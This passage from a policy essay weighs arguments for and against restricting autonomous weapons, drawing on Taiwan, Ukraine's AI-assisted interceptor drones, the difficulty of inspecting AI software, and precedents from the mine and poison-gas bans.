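Ukraine has perhaps a quarter of Russia's population, and Taiwan's 23 million people face a country of 1.4 billion. Neither can field as many soldiers as its opponent. Weapons that need fewer people might help them hold out, and might also deter an attack. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons if China invaded, giving other forces about a month to arrive. China would jam every radio link it could, so many of those weapons would have to work without a human operator. On this view, restrictions agreed in peacetime help the larger army, and calling the smaller one desperate only makes its self-defence sound suspicious.

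The argument is strong against a total ban, but much weaker against the narrower rules. Taiwan could still use autonomous weapons against landing ships in the Taiwan Strait under rules that ban targeting people and limit where and how long a weapon operates. But the rules would make its defence harder. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and China has practised moving troops on civilian ferries. Taiwan would need a person to approve attacks on those ferries, or would have to let them through.

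It is also unclear whether autonomy favours the smaller country. It reduces the need for soldiers but increases the need for motors, batteries and cameras. China makes more small drones than the rest of the world combined, and Russia has shown that it can produce cheap drones by the thousand. If both sides automate, the war may depend less on population and more on manufacturing, which would leave the smaller country no more likely to win.

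The second argument for leaving armies unrestricted is that their weapons are becoming more precise. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet, says that interceptor drones with AI assistance succeed up to 95 per cent of the time and account for nearly 30 per cent of the aircraft and drones Ukraine shoots down. These interceptions stop attack drones that could otherwise hit apartment blocks. Better guidance also reduces misses, which can kill people in towns.

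Most of these gains would survive the proposed restrictions. An interceptor attacks other machines, and a rule that people must choose the target would still allow terminal guidance. To show that the rule does harm, its opponents would need evidence that software chooses targets better than people do in the kind of battle a losing army fights. No public trial has tested this.

Ukraine's defence ministry seems to think it can manage with such a rule. According to UNITED24 Media, the ministry's current regulations forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target near the end of an attack. The restriction is holding in a war for survival, although Ukraine is also testing drones that would break it. Hoskins thinks the verification requirement is an illusion because the operator is under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, Ukraine can keep the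 rule partly because it restricts so little.

### What inspectors can see

Weapons inspectors have used physical evidence to solve hard problems. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told them apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent test, because researchers can only partly work out what happens inside a neural network, and their methods do not yet give results that every expert would accept.

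Even a perfect test of a drone's software would be out of date after the next update. A technician could load a different program onto a thousand approved drones within two days of their inspection, and during a war there would be no inspectors to check them.

Wreckage and launch records could provide some evidence of how a drone was operated. A drone with neither a radio link nor an optical fibre cannot receive approval after launch, and investigators can look for an antenna or a spool of fibre in the wreck. Before launch, a crew could also save a sealed record of each drone's target list, search area and time limit, and keep it on the ground, where it would survive the explosion. A government accused of deliberately attacking a neighbour could then produce the record. Guilty governments would claim to have lost theirs, so the scheme would mostly help truthful ones. A losing government might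 value that when it badly needs a neighbour to believe it.

A treaty can also lapse even when compliance is easy to inspect. New START limited American and Russian nuclear warheads and let inspectors count missiles, but it expired in February 2026.

### Restraint on one side only

Poland objected that the ban on mines binds only scrupulous states. One answer to this objection is to make the rule conditional. Many states that joined the 1925 ban on poison gas kept the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, and Morrow's findings suggest that fear of retaliation did much to keep armies from using it first. The mine ban allows no such exception. If it did, Poland and Lithuania could have stayed in the treaty and still prepared to answer Russian mines with their own.

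A rule on autonomous weapons that binds each side only while the other obeys it would be easy to abuse, because soldiers often cannot tell whether a drone had a pilot. A losing government that wanted to drop the rule could accuse its enemy of breaking it first, and nobody could disprove the claim.

### Empty depots

A better argument for restrictions is that a ban can have most of its effect years before anyone is tempted to break it. Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). ReliefWeb records that Finland got rid of its last million in August 2015 and that Poland finished destroying a similar number in April 2016. When the two countries decided to leave the treaty in 2025, they had to wait out the notice period and then start making mines again. A country that lost a war within a year of such a decision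 would have had few or no mines to use. Ukraine had kept half its old stock, so it had mines from the first day of its war.

Poland's government sees its empty depots as the problem. A lack of weapons would stop a cornered regime from acting recklessly, but it also weakens a democracy that expects an invasion, and no treaty can take weapons away from only the regime.

Bans can also discourage suppliers in countries that never joined them. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped production in 2016 after years of pressure from campaigners and investors. The cluster munitions that the United States sent to Ukraine in 2023 came from old stocks.

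How long a losing state would need to break a ban depends on the weapon. An army that has obeyed a ban on autonomous drones will still have ordinary drones, and it can copy the software from an ally or a captured wreck. It will lack tested target lists and officers trained to use autonomous drones, which should delay it by some weeks or months. A navy that has never built a submarine able to hunt alone for months would need years to get one.
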